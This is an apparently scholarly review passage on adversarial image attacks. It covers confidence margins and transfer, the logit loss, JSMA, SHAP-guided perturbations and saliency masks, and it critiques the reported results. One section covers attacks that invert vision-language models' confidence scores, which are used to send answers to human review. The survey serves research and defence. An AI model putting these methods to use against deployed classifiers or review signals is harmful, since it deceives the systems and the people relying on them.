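The penalty $f$ falls as the logit of the target class rises relative to the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, it stops falling once the two are equal, so the rest of the search shrinks the perturbation and the image ends up at the decision boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, it keeps falling until the target logit is 20 higher, which makes the target class about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. A binary search finds the smallest weight $\lambda$ at which the attack succeeds, because a larger weight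 makes the search greedy and the perturbation bigger than necessary.

The choice of $f$ also affects image fidelity. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on handwritten digits. With a random target class, cross-entropy and the logit difference both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed about 25% more L2 distortion.

To test transfer, they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. The share of adversarial images that transferred rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. They also attacked a network protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy. Transfer to this network reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

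Carlini and Wagner report distortion only at $\kappa = 0$, where the average L2 distance on digit images was 1.76 for a random target class. The smallest possible distance can't fall as $\kappa$ rises, because any image that meets the larger margin also meets the smaller one. They also found that the target logit rises almost linearly along the line from the original to the adversarial image, with a correlation above 0.9. If that trend continues beyond the decision boundary, the distance needed is proportional to the initial logit gap plus $\kappa$. An image whose target logit starts 20 below the highest logit would then need about twice the distortion at $\kappa = 20$ as at $\kappa = 0$.

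Raising $\kappa$ too far reduces transfer. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tested 9,000 adversarial digits per setting on a distilled network. Success peaked at $\kappa = 50$ and then fell for random and for the hardest target classes, because at very large margins the attack often failed even on the undefended network used to build the images. The best $\kappa$ also depends on the surrogate, since networks have logits of different scales. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, distillation raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, so a margin of 20 is much smaller relative to the logits of the distilled network.

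### What transfer depends on

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also prefer maximum-confidence attacks, which they use in their experiments, to minimum-distance ones. They cite earlier work for the claim that confident mistakes transfer better, but acknowledge that these need larger changes. Their main contribution is explaining what transfer depends on.

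They measure transfer by the target model's loss on the adversarial image and approximate this loss as linear. Suppose the attacker moves an L2 distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$. The target's loss $\ell$ then rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon\, \|\nabla \ell\|_2 \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\nabla\hat\ell \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2}.$$

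Two of their three quantities come straight from this formula. One is the size of the target's gradient, which limits the damage any attack of a given size can do. The other is the alignment of the two gradients, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 1, the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack.

The remaining quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss on a given image changes when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack is more likely to overfit the surrogate.

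Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that separate handwritten 8s from 9s, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. They used linear models, kernel methods, small neural networks and random forests, each with stronger and weaker regularisation, which makes the learned function smoother. Within each type that they could attack directly, the more strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses and produced images that transferred better. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box error. Experiments on Android malware gave similar results. The neural networks for the digits had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the figures may not carry over to ImageNet models.

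Better transfer also reduced image fidelity here. Images needed larger changes to cross the decision boundary of a smoother surrogate. Irregular surrogates misclassified images that were closer to the original, but other models didn't make the same mistakes.

### A linear illustration

A hypothetical calculation connects $\kappa$ with gradient alignment. Suppose the surrogate and the target are both linear, and both give the correct class a lead of $m$ logits over the wrong one. Their gradients have the same length $G$ and a cosine similarity of $c$. Moving a distance $d$ in the direction that reduces the surrogate's lead fastest leaves a lead of $m - Gd$ on the surrogate, but reduces it only to $m - cGd$ on the target.

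To give the wrong class a lead of $\kappa$ on the surrogate, the attacker needs $d = (m + \kappa)/G$. The target errs when $cGd$ exceeds $m$, which gives

$$c(m + \kappa) > m, \quad \text{or} \quad \kappa > m\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right).$$

The distance needed is $m/(cG)$, compared with $m/G$ to reach the surrogate's own boundary, so distortion grows by a factor of $1/c$:

| Cosine similarity $c$ | $\kappa$ must exceed | Distortion compared with $\kappa = 0$ | Loss of PSNR |
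|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11$m$ | 1.1 times | 0.9 dB |
| 0.5 | $m$ | 2 times | 6 dB |
| 0.25 | 3$m$ | 4 times | 12 dB |
| 0.1 | 9$m$ | 10 times | 20 dB |

At $c = 0.25$, the perturbation has to be four times as large as the one that fools the surrogate. If the target's gradient were also half as long as the surrogate's, that would rise to eight times. If $c$ is zero or negative, no value of $\kappa$ fools the target. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so extra confidence can transfer within a reasonable perturbation budget only if the models share something that aligns their gradients.

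In real networks the gradient changes during the attack, so no single value of $c$ describes all of it. The calculation still suggests two ways to improve transfer. The attacker can push further in the same direction, which makes the change more visible, or find a direction that the models share more. Averaging several surrogates probably helps find such a direction, and an explanation signal might too.

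### The logit loss in targeted attacks

As *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out, an untargeted attack is like a targeted one that may choose the easiest label. Targeted attacks transfer much less often, because the unseen model has to make one particular mistake. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that a very simple change to the loss helps considerably. In place of cross-entropy they minimise

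$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t,$$

so the attack raises the logit of the target class without limit.

One argument against cross-entropy is that it stalls once the surrogate is confident in the target class. Its derivative with respect to the target logit is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the target class's probability, so the derivative's size falls from 0.5 at $p_t = 0.5$ to 0.001 at $p_t = 0.999$. The derivative of the logit loss is always $-1$.

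Zhao and colleagues tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a budget of 16/255. All attacks used momentum, smoothing of the gradient, and random resizing and padding of the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, these were the targeted success rates in percent:

| Target model | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
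| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

The two losses look similar on DenseNet-121 after 20 iterations, a common limit in earlier work. Their results differ more in later iterations, when cross-entropy has nearly stopped improving.

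The shrinking derivative can't be the whole explanation, though. These attacks keep only the sign of the gradient, so each step has the same length however small the gradient becomes. The direction must matter as well. Let $w_i$ be the weights that turn the network's last features into the logit of class $i$. The gradient formula in *S$^4$ST* (2024) can be rearranged to show that cross-entropy moves those features in the direction

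$$(1-p_t)\left[w_t - \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\, w_i\right].$$

The factor in front shrinks as confidence grows, but taking the sign of the gradient removes it. The sum inside the brackets remains, and it consists mostly of the few rival classes that are still likely under the surrogate. Much of the cross-entropy update therefore goes toward suppressing those rivals, which may differ on another model. With the logit loss, the update follows $w_t$ alone.

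Results from Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, fit this reading. They found that under cross-entropy the target class's lead over its rivals stops growing after a few iterations, while under the logit loss it keeps growing. They then divided all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which spreads the sum over more rivals. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, success after 300 iterations rose from 42.7% at $T = 1$ (ordinary cross-entropy) to 77.8% at $T = 5$, then fell to 72.3% at $T = 100$, close to the 71.8% of the logit loss. They also show that at very high temperatures the two losses push in nearly the same direction. Some pressure on rivals evidently helps, as long as it isn't concentrated on a few. The best temperature varies, though, and with VGG-16 as the surrogate $T = 5$ did worse than the logit loss.

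Carlini and Wagner's penalty acts against only the highest-scoring competing class. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks using this penalty transferred less well than attacks using the logit loss at every value of $\kappa$ tried. Raising $\kappa$ generally improved transfer up to a point and then reduced it, as in the experiments on digits.

The benefit of the logit loss depends on the difficulty of the task. When the target class was the one the model already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%. When the attacker used several surrogates, some similar in design to the target model, the two losses were almost equal after 100 iterations, at 88.1% and 87.7%.

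The same researchers tried 100 adversarial images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. The returned labels included the chosen wrong label for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. They no longer included the correct label for 51% of images with either loss, so the logit loss had no advantage when any wrong label counted as success.

Both losses used the same per-pixel budget, so the gain didn't require a larger maximum change. In a separate test with ten target classes, halving the budget to 8/255 lowered the success of the logit loss on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but only from 99.4% to 92.6% with four ResNets as surrogates. An attacker with several surrogates can therefore keep the image closer to the original and still succeed more often than with one surrogate at the full budget.

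When Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation budget, the perturbations showed recognisable features of the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that different models learn and people also recognise. If so, pushing for higher confidence helps an attack transfer because it adds evidence for the wrong class that other models also use.

### When confidence does not transfer

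Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked a different kind of confidence in four models that answer questions about pictures, and found little transfer. Systems built on such models may use a confidence score to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to a person. The attack changed the picture by at most 8/255 and had to leave the answer exactly the same. It lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

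They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores. For each combination of model and question set, they took the median AUROC over seven measures of confidence, including the probability of the answer and small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. These medians ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 before the attack. Afterwards, all were at or below 0.09, so wrong answers nearly always received higher confidence than correct ones. This attacker knew which answers were correct. For two of the measures, they also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who still pushed AUROC below 0.5 for every combination of model and question set.

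The effect was much weaker on other models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the altered pictures and the answers to a second, independently trained model and asked it to judge whether each answer was correct. Its average AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.571, while the attacked model's own scores on the same pictures were near 0.05. The second model was already weak at this task, so the drop still removed more than half of its advantage over chance. The second model's AUROC fell to 0.287 when the attacker could also use its gradients.

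Several differences could explain why confidence helped transfer in the classifier experiments but hardly transferred here, and the most important is probably what the attack has to change. An attack on a classifier adds evidence for a wrong class that other classifiers have also learned to recognise. Here the answer must stay the same, so the attack can change only how confident one particular network appears, and nothing in training makes two networks represent confidence in the same way. In a further test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also required the probabilities of each next piece of text to stay close to their original values. For one of the readings based on internal states, an average of 62% of the effect remained, so much of what the attack changed barely showed in the model's output.

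The four vision-language models also had less in common than Carlini and Wagner's two digit classifiers. The digit classifiers shared a design and were trained on halves of the same dataset, so their gradients were probably well aligned. The vision-language models differ in design and range from 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The attack was also less suited to transfer, because it was a form of PGD against a single model, at half the budget of most transfer experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. A confidence attack designed for transfer might therefore do better.

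Transfer can be low between image classifiers as well as vision-language models. When Zhao and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate and ran the logit loss for 300 iterations, the other three classifiers assigned the chosen label to only 2.9% to 5.3% of images.

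## Choosing pixels by saliency or SHAP value

Unlike confidence, saliency and SHAP values rank the pixels, so an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on the most influential ones.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It is a targeted attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible, however much each one changes. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. The loss gradient in FGSM merges these derivatives into one number per pixel, while JSMA separates a pixel's effect on the target class $t$ from its effect on all other classes:

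$$a_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency of pixel $i$ is then

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. Papernot and colleagues define the rule for probabilities but compute it from logits, because softmax produces extreme derivatives. Using probabilities would also make the second condition redundant. Because they sum to 1, $b_i$ would equal $-a_i$, and the saliency would be $a_i^2$.

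With logits, very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of each pair of pixels and then scores the pair. A hypothetical linear classifier with two classes, given an image of three black pixels, outputs a logit of 0 for the target class and 10 for the correct class. The derivatives for pixels B and C are from an example by Papernot and colleagues.

| Pixels turned white | Change in target logit | Change in other logit | Saliency |
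|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | +5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| A and B | +7 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| A and C | +1.5 | −7 | 10.5 |
| B and C | +4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

When pixels are scored one at a time, only A qualifies, and turning it white leaves the target class with a logit of 2, against 9 for the other class. When they are scored in pairs, B and C rank first. Turning both white moves the target logit to 4.5 and the other to 4.1, so the target class wins, which no other pair achieves. A simpler score, $a_i - b_i$, would also have ranked C (5.5) and B (4.9) above A (3), without a search over pairs.

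The attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and take the highest.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the model gives the target label or if the attack has reached its limit, which was 14.5% of the pixels in the main experiment.

Papernot and colleagues tested their saliency-map attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, by targeting all nine wrong labels for each of 30,000 MNIST digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, probably because the attack can only add ink and these digits have little of it. A version that removes ink by darkening pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time.

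*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced a version of JSMA that needs no chosen target class. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) added 20,000 images generated by JSMA and two weighted variants to the MNIST training set, which made networks trained on the enlarged set more resistant to these attacks.

### Few pixels, large changes

Only 4% of the pixels change, but each goes to full brightness. If 32 black pixels turn white, the L2 norm of the change is 5.7 and the PSNR is 13.9 dB, about 10 dB lower than if every pixel changed by 16 levels. Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the digits, which is a weaker requirement than the changes going unnoticed. Participants correctly labelled 95.3% of the original digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. Papernot and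 colleagues also found that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the adversarial images than in clean ones, so a simple program could have detected the adversarial images.

JSMA also changes more pixels than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner reran it with random target classes, it changed an average of 56 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10, while their own L0 attack changed 16 and 13. JSMA's MNIST average was higher than the 32 originally reported, partly because Carlini and Wagner counted every success, however many pixels it took.

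Their attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It finds a small perturbation with their L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiply its gradient by the amount it changed, which is a simple attribution score. When they froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels. The rest of the advantage over JSMA probably comes from the search. JSMA sets each chosen pixel to full brightness and never revisits it, whereas Carlini and Wagner readjust all the remaining pixels in every round.

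Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, the attack took more than an hour and a half on average to produce nine adversarial digits.

JSMA is impractical on ImageNet because it searches over pairs of values. An input image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so JSMA would have to score about 36 billion pairs at every step. Removing the search over pairs sharply lowers its success rate, so Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing on every image. Their own L0 attack always succeeded and, for a random target class, changed an average of 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image.

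Papernot and colleagues tested their images only on the network that supplied the Jacobian, so they did not measure transfer. When they started from a blank image and targeted 0, 2, 3 or 5, the added pixels formed a recognisable version of the target digit. Recognisable features might help an attack transfer, as they seem to with the logit loss. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, also starting from a blank image, produced no recognisable digits, so an attack that changes fewer pixels may give other models less evidence for the wrong class.

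### Sizing each change by its SHAP value

JSMA changes every chosen pixel by the maximum amount. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) use SHAP values both to choose the pixels and to decide how much to change each one. They first plotted SHAP values against brightness. Medium-brightness pixels, around 0.4 in animal photographs and 0.3 or lower in digits, had little influence, while very dark and very bright pixels had the most. A linear model would produce the same pattern, since its SHAP value for a pixel is the pixel's weight times its difference from its average.

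The attack moves influential pixels away from black or white. For pixels whose SHAP value $\phi_i$ has a magnitude of at least $v$,

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} x_i - \epsilon\,|\phi_i| & \text{if } x_i \geq 1-h \\ x_i + \epsilon\,|\phi_i| & \text{if } x_i \leq h. \end{cases}$$

All other pixels stay as they are. Mollard and colleagues recommend an $h$ between 0.2 and 0.3. They suggest starting with $v = 2\sigma$ and $\epsilon = 1/(20\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the SHAP values. The smallest change is then 0.1, or about 26 of 255 levels, and a pixel with a SHAP value of $5\sigma$ changes by 64 levels. The attack leaves most of the image intact, but every pixel it alters changes by more than the usual budget of 16/255.

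The formula also conflicts with the accompanying text, which says that pixels supporting the class should move towards the middle and pixels opposing it towards black or white. The formula ignores the sign of the SHAP value and moves both kinds towards the middle. In a linear model with two pixels at 0.9, both averaging 0.4, and weights of 2 and −2, the SHAP values are 1 and −1. Darkening both pixels by 0.1 changes the score by −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel out. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack presumably worked because supporting pixels outweigh opposing ones in an image that the model classifies confidently.

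Mollard and colleagues compared the attack with FGSM on four models, which had 97% to 99.5% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the share of images misclassified under attack, with each attack's $\epsilon$ in brackets:

| Images | Model | FGSM | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces (cat, dog, wild) | Small network, 76,000 parameters | 52% (0.2) | 73% (50) |
| Women's and men's faces | Small network, 76,000 parameters | 69% (0.2) | 98% (60) |
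| MNIST digits | Small network, 450,000 parameters | 34% (0.2) | 60% (1.5) |
| Cats and dogs | EfficientNetB7, 66 million parameters | 98% (0.01) | 89% (80) |

The SHAP attack's misclassification rate of 98% shows that it pushed most images towards the wrong class rather than merely degrading them. If the model could no longer recognise anything, it would still be right about half the time, because the two classes are balanced.

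### Is the SHAP attack better than a gradient attack?

The two $\epsilon$ values are on different scales. In FGSM, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 changes every pixel value by 51 levels. In the SHAP attack, $\epsilon$ multiplies the SHAP values, so the change produced by an $\epsilon$ of 50 depends on their size. Mollard and colleagues chose both values by eye so that the changes looked faint or, on MNIST, slight and comparable. They report no norm, PSNR or test with participants.

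Their description of the changes as imperceptible is hard to accept. Ignoring clipping at black and white, FGSM with a budget of 0.2 gives a PSNR of about 14 dB. That budget is more than five times the change that the median participant noticed across Sen and colleagues' panda photograph. FGSM's budget was small only on the cat and dog images, at about 2.6 levels, and it beat the SHAP attack on them. Those images have 76,800 values and the faces have 12,288, and FGSM's effect grows with the number of values it can change.

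Mollard and colleagues compared their SHAP attack only with FGSM, which they describe as probably the best-known attack and whose simplicity they wanted to match. They credit the version they tested to Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the iterative attack (I-FGSM), but they print only the one-step formula and give no number of steps, leaving it unclear which version they ran. One-step FGSM is much weaker. In Carlini and Wagner's targeted tests on MNIST, it reached a random target class for only 42% of images, even with the best budget for each image. I-FGSM reached the target every time, with an average L-infinity distance of 0.19. On a similar network, I-FGSM would therefore probably have beaten the SHAP attack's 60% success rate within the 0.2 budget given to FGSM.

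Mollard and colleagues attribute FGSM's failures to gradient masking, where the gradient carries little useful information, and argue that SHAP values avoid this because they don't depend on the loss. This is possible, because when a model is almost certain of the correct class, the cross-entropy gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and FGSM then leaves the pixel unchanged. But an attacker can avoid this problem by using the gradient of the logits. Mollard and colleagues didn't test that method, or a model designed to hide its gradients.

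SHAP values take far more computation than a single gradient, and they require a set of other images to calculate the average output. If both attacks had been given equal time, the gradient attack could have taken many steps. Mollard and colleagues also tested each attack only on the model it was built for, so their results provide no evidence about transfer to other models.

### Removing changes that do not help

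An attacker can also use SHAP values to correct an existing attack. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) explained the model's output after an attack and checked every changed feature. They counted a change as an attack error if the feature still supported the correct class. The error rate averaged 36% across eight models and was 49.4% on MNIST, the only image task.

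The MNIST attack added random noise to the background, so chance would produce an error rate near one half. The measure can also count helpful changes as errors. Reducing a pixel's SHAP value for the correct class from 0.5 to 0.2 helps the attack, but it counts as an error because the value is still positive.

Amich and Eshete then computed the explanations before the attack and changed only features that supported the correct class. Accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 points on average, but seven of the eight models were malware classifiers. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 8.4 points, from 33.1% to 24.7%, and the error rate fell only from 49.4% to 43.4%. Amich and Eshete suggest that inaccurate and unstable explanations caused the remaining errors. Instability can't account for much, because the SHAP values for an MNIST image differed by only about 1% between runs. More likely, changing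 many pixels at once alters what other pixels contribute, so the original explanation no longer fits.

A second paper by Amich and Eshete, *EG-Booster* (2021), turned this idea into an add-on for other attacks. It starts from a finished adversarial image and the SHAP values of the original image. Pixels with negative values already count against the correct class, so EG-Booster restores them to their original values one at a time, undoing any restoration that would make a successful attack fail. If the model still gives the correct label, EG-Booster adds random changes to pixels with positive values, within the perturbation budget, until the label changes or no pixels remain. It uses only the signs of the SHAP values, and its results were almost identical across repeated runs.

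These are some of the results with a budget of 0.3:

| Model | Attack | Success before | Success after | Number of changed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | FGSM, L-infinity | 28.2% | 89.7% | +14% |
| MNIST network | I-FGSM, L-infinity | 49.9% | 89.1% | +14% |
| CIFAR-10 network | PGD, L-infinity | 91.1% | 92.3% | −51% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 99.2% | 99.2% | −52% |
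| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | PGD, L2 | 9.7% | 18.4% | −41% |

Across all attacks tested, success rose by an average of 28.8 points on MNIST, 6.2 on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on the adversarially trained model. The largest gains came where the original attack was weak, and some of those attacks were weaker than they should have been. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, I-FGSM reached the easiest wrong class for every MNIST image at an average L-infinity distance of 0.14. Here it fooled the model on only half the images with about twice that budget. The networks differed, but poor attack settings more likely explain such a large gap.

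Changing fewer features on CIFAR-10 is a more convincing benefit. If all the changes are equally large, halving their number raises the PSNR by 3 dB. The changes are still clearly visible, because changing half the values by 0.3 gives a PSNR of only about 13.5 dB.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the SHAP values. EG-Booster checks the model's prediction after restoring each pixel, which alone would remove many unnecessary changes. Amich and Eshete compare each attack with its boosted version, but not with the same search over randomly chosen pixels. The checks also make the method slow, at an average of 27 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network and 82 on the ResNet-50. Because EG-Booster depends on these predictions, it improves attacks on a model that the attacker can query. Its results don't show whether the images would transfer to a model that is closed to queries.

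### Using SHAP values to detect attacks

Defenders can also use SHAP values to detect adversarial images. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, found that Inception v3's SHAP values were generally smaller for adversarial ImageNet pictures than for clean ones. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two by their SHAP values. The best, a random forest, classified 99.81% to 99.87% of test images correctly. All the adversarial images came from I-FGSM with one setting of $\epsilon$, so these figures may not hold for other attacks.

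Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used a wider range of attacks and computed SHAP values for the neurons just before the output layer instead of the pixels. For their CIFAR-10 model, this gives 640 numbers per image (64 neurons times 10 classes), which they passed to a small neural network that tells adversarial images from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, and about as high for types of attack left out of training. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applied the idea to network intrusion detectors.

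Fidel and colleagues left the study of attackers who know about the detector to future work. They note that such an attack would be hard to build because computing SHAP values isn't a differentiable operation. An attacker could still try to approximate that computation.

A later test of another explanation-based detector shows that high detection rates can be misleading. AmI, a 2018 method for face recognition, strengthens neurons linked to features such as the eyes and nose, then flags the image if this changes the predicted identity. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could reproduce AmI's published results only by retuning one parameter for each attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. With the default value, AmI detected 66% of FGSM images instead of 91%, and 19% of images from one kind of patch attack instead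 of 97%.

Ma and Ye also found a setting that detected every successful image from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it raised false alarms on most benign images. By their counts, the detector flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images on which the attack had failed to change the model's answer, which Ma and Ye count as benign. With the default setting, it flagged 10 of 4,251 such images.

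## Confining the change to the regions that matter

JSMA and the SHAP attacks pick pixels one at a time. An attacker can also use an explanation more simply, by perturbing only the region that a saliency map highlights. This restriction can't raise the highest loss an attack could reach on the attacked model, so its main purpose is to preserve image fidelity.

### The mask step

The attacker multiplies each step by a mask $M$, which has one value per pixel:

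$$x^*_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot M \odot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A hard mask, usually made by applying a threshold to the map, is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. A soft mask uses the map's values directly, so the change fades out gradually. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues against hard object masks because they can leave an obvious boundary and treat every part of the object as equally important.

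A soft mask made from the saliency gradient partly undoes the sign function. *MS-GAGA* (2025), which perturbs AI-generated fake images, multiplies the sign of the gradient by the gradient's absolute value on the original image. If the attack starts from that image, the first step follows the ordinary gradient, because a number's sign times its absolute value is the number itself. Later steps use the sign of the current gradient but keep the magnitudes from the original image.

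Suppose a mask covers a share $f$ of the pixel values, and these hold a share $s$ of the gradient's total magnitude. If the loss is roughly linear, a masked sign step raises it only $s$ times as much as a full step. To match the full step, the attacker has to enlarge the masked change by a factor of $1/s$, which makes the mean squared error over the whole image $f/s^2$ times that of the full step. The mask therefore reduces the error only if $s > \sqrt{f}$.

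If a mask covers a quarter of the image, it must hold more than half of the gradient for the masked attack to match the effect of a full-image attack at a higher PSNR. If it holds 60%, a change of 16 levels has to grow to about 27 levels inside the mask, and the PSNR of the whole image rises only from 24.05 to 25.6 dB.

*DDSA* (2026) uses integrated gradients to choose the region to perturb, and reports that success stayed very high as that region shrank from 100% to 40% of the image. This is a fairly mild restriction, as the attacks described next leave much more of the image untouched.

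### PGD guided by CAMERAS

Grad-CAM maps are too coarse for precise masks. On a ResNet, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in a 224-pixel map. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) makes sharper maps by enlarging the image in steps to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and averaging the feature maps and gradients across all sizes. It also keeps a separate gradient for each position, whereas Grad-CAM reduces each feature map's gradients to one weight. On COCO photographs with ResNet-50, the highest point of the CAMERAS map fell on the labelled object 69.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM.

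They then used PGD to push each image towards its least likely class $t$ while minimising

$$J(x^*, t) + 50\,\|(1-\Psi) \odot \delta\|_2,$$

where $\Psi$ is the saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. Changes cost nothing where $\Psi$ is 1 and most where it is 0, which makes this a soft penalty and not a strict mask. Across the ImageNet validation set, the norm of the perturbation fell by 56.5% on average, with a "fooling confidence" of 99.99% on ResNet-50. The example pictures, which have a limit of 12/255, also show much fainter noise than ordinary PGD.

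If the norm is L2, this reduction raises PSNR by 7.2 dB. Leaving 81% of the pixels unchanged and altering the rest as before would have the same effect. Jalwana and colleagues compared their attack only with ordinary PGD, which does not shrink a perturbation that already works, so almost any penalty on size would lower the norm. A comparison with the same penalty spread evenly over the image would show how much the saliency map contributes. Their result is also for the attacked model, not for transfer to other models.

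### Saliency Attack

An attacker who can only query the target model can't compute its saliency gradient. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead takes the mask from a salient-object detector, a separate network that finds the objects that stand out in a picture. The mask is therefore not an explanation of the attacked model, though Dai and colleagues observe that it roughly matches the bright area of the model's saliency map. *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* (2022) similarly uses two kinds of detector to find an object region, then confines a query attack called SimBA to that region.

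Saliency Attack looks for a small part of the masked region that is enough to change the label:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keep the parts inside the mask.
2. Add or subtract the full budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels) in each block, and rank the blocks by how far they reduce the logit margin.
3. Split the best block into smaller ones and reverse the change in each, keeping reversals that help. Continue down to single pixels if necessary.
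4. Return to the next-best block, and stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They also added the same mask to two existing query attacks, Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack. To judge visibility, they used MAD (most apparent distortion), the metric that came closest to human scores in Fezza and colleagues' study. Lower values are better, and they counted images scoring 30 or less as basically imperceptible. These are the results with up to 10,000 queries per image:

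| Attack | Success | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Pixels changed | L2 | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 22.17 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, masked | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 13.47 | 45.4 |
| Square | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 25.35 | 57.7 |
| Square, masked | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 14.56 | 38.7 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 3.63 | 12.6 |

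Masking lowered the two older attacks' success rates by only a few points, but its effect on visibility was uneven. It made Square Attack's changes less visible, since that attack starts with vertical stripes over the whole picture. For Parsimonious Attack, the average score improved, but the share of successful images under the MAD threshold fell. Dai and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at a few example images, so the 85.8% does not measure what people notice.

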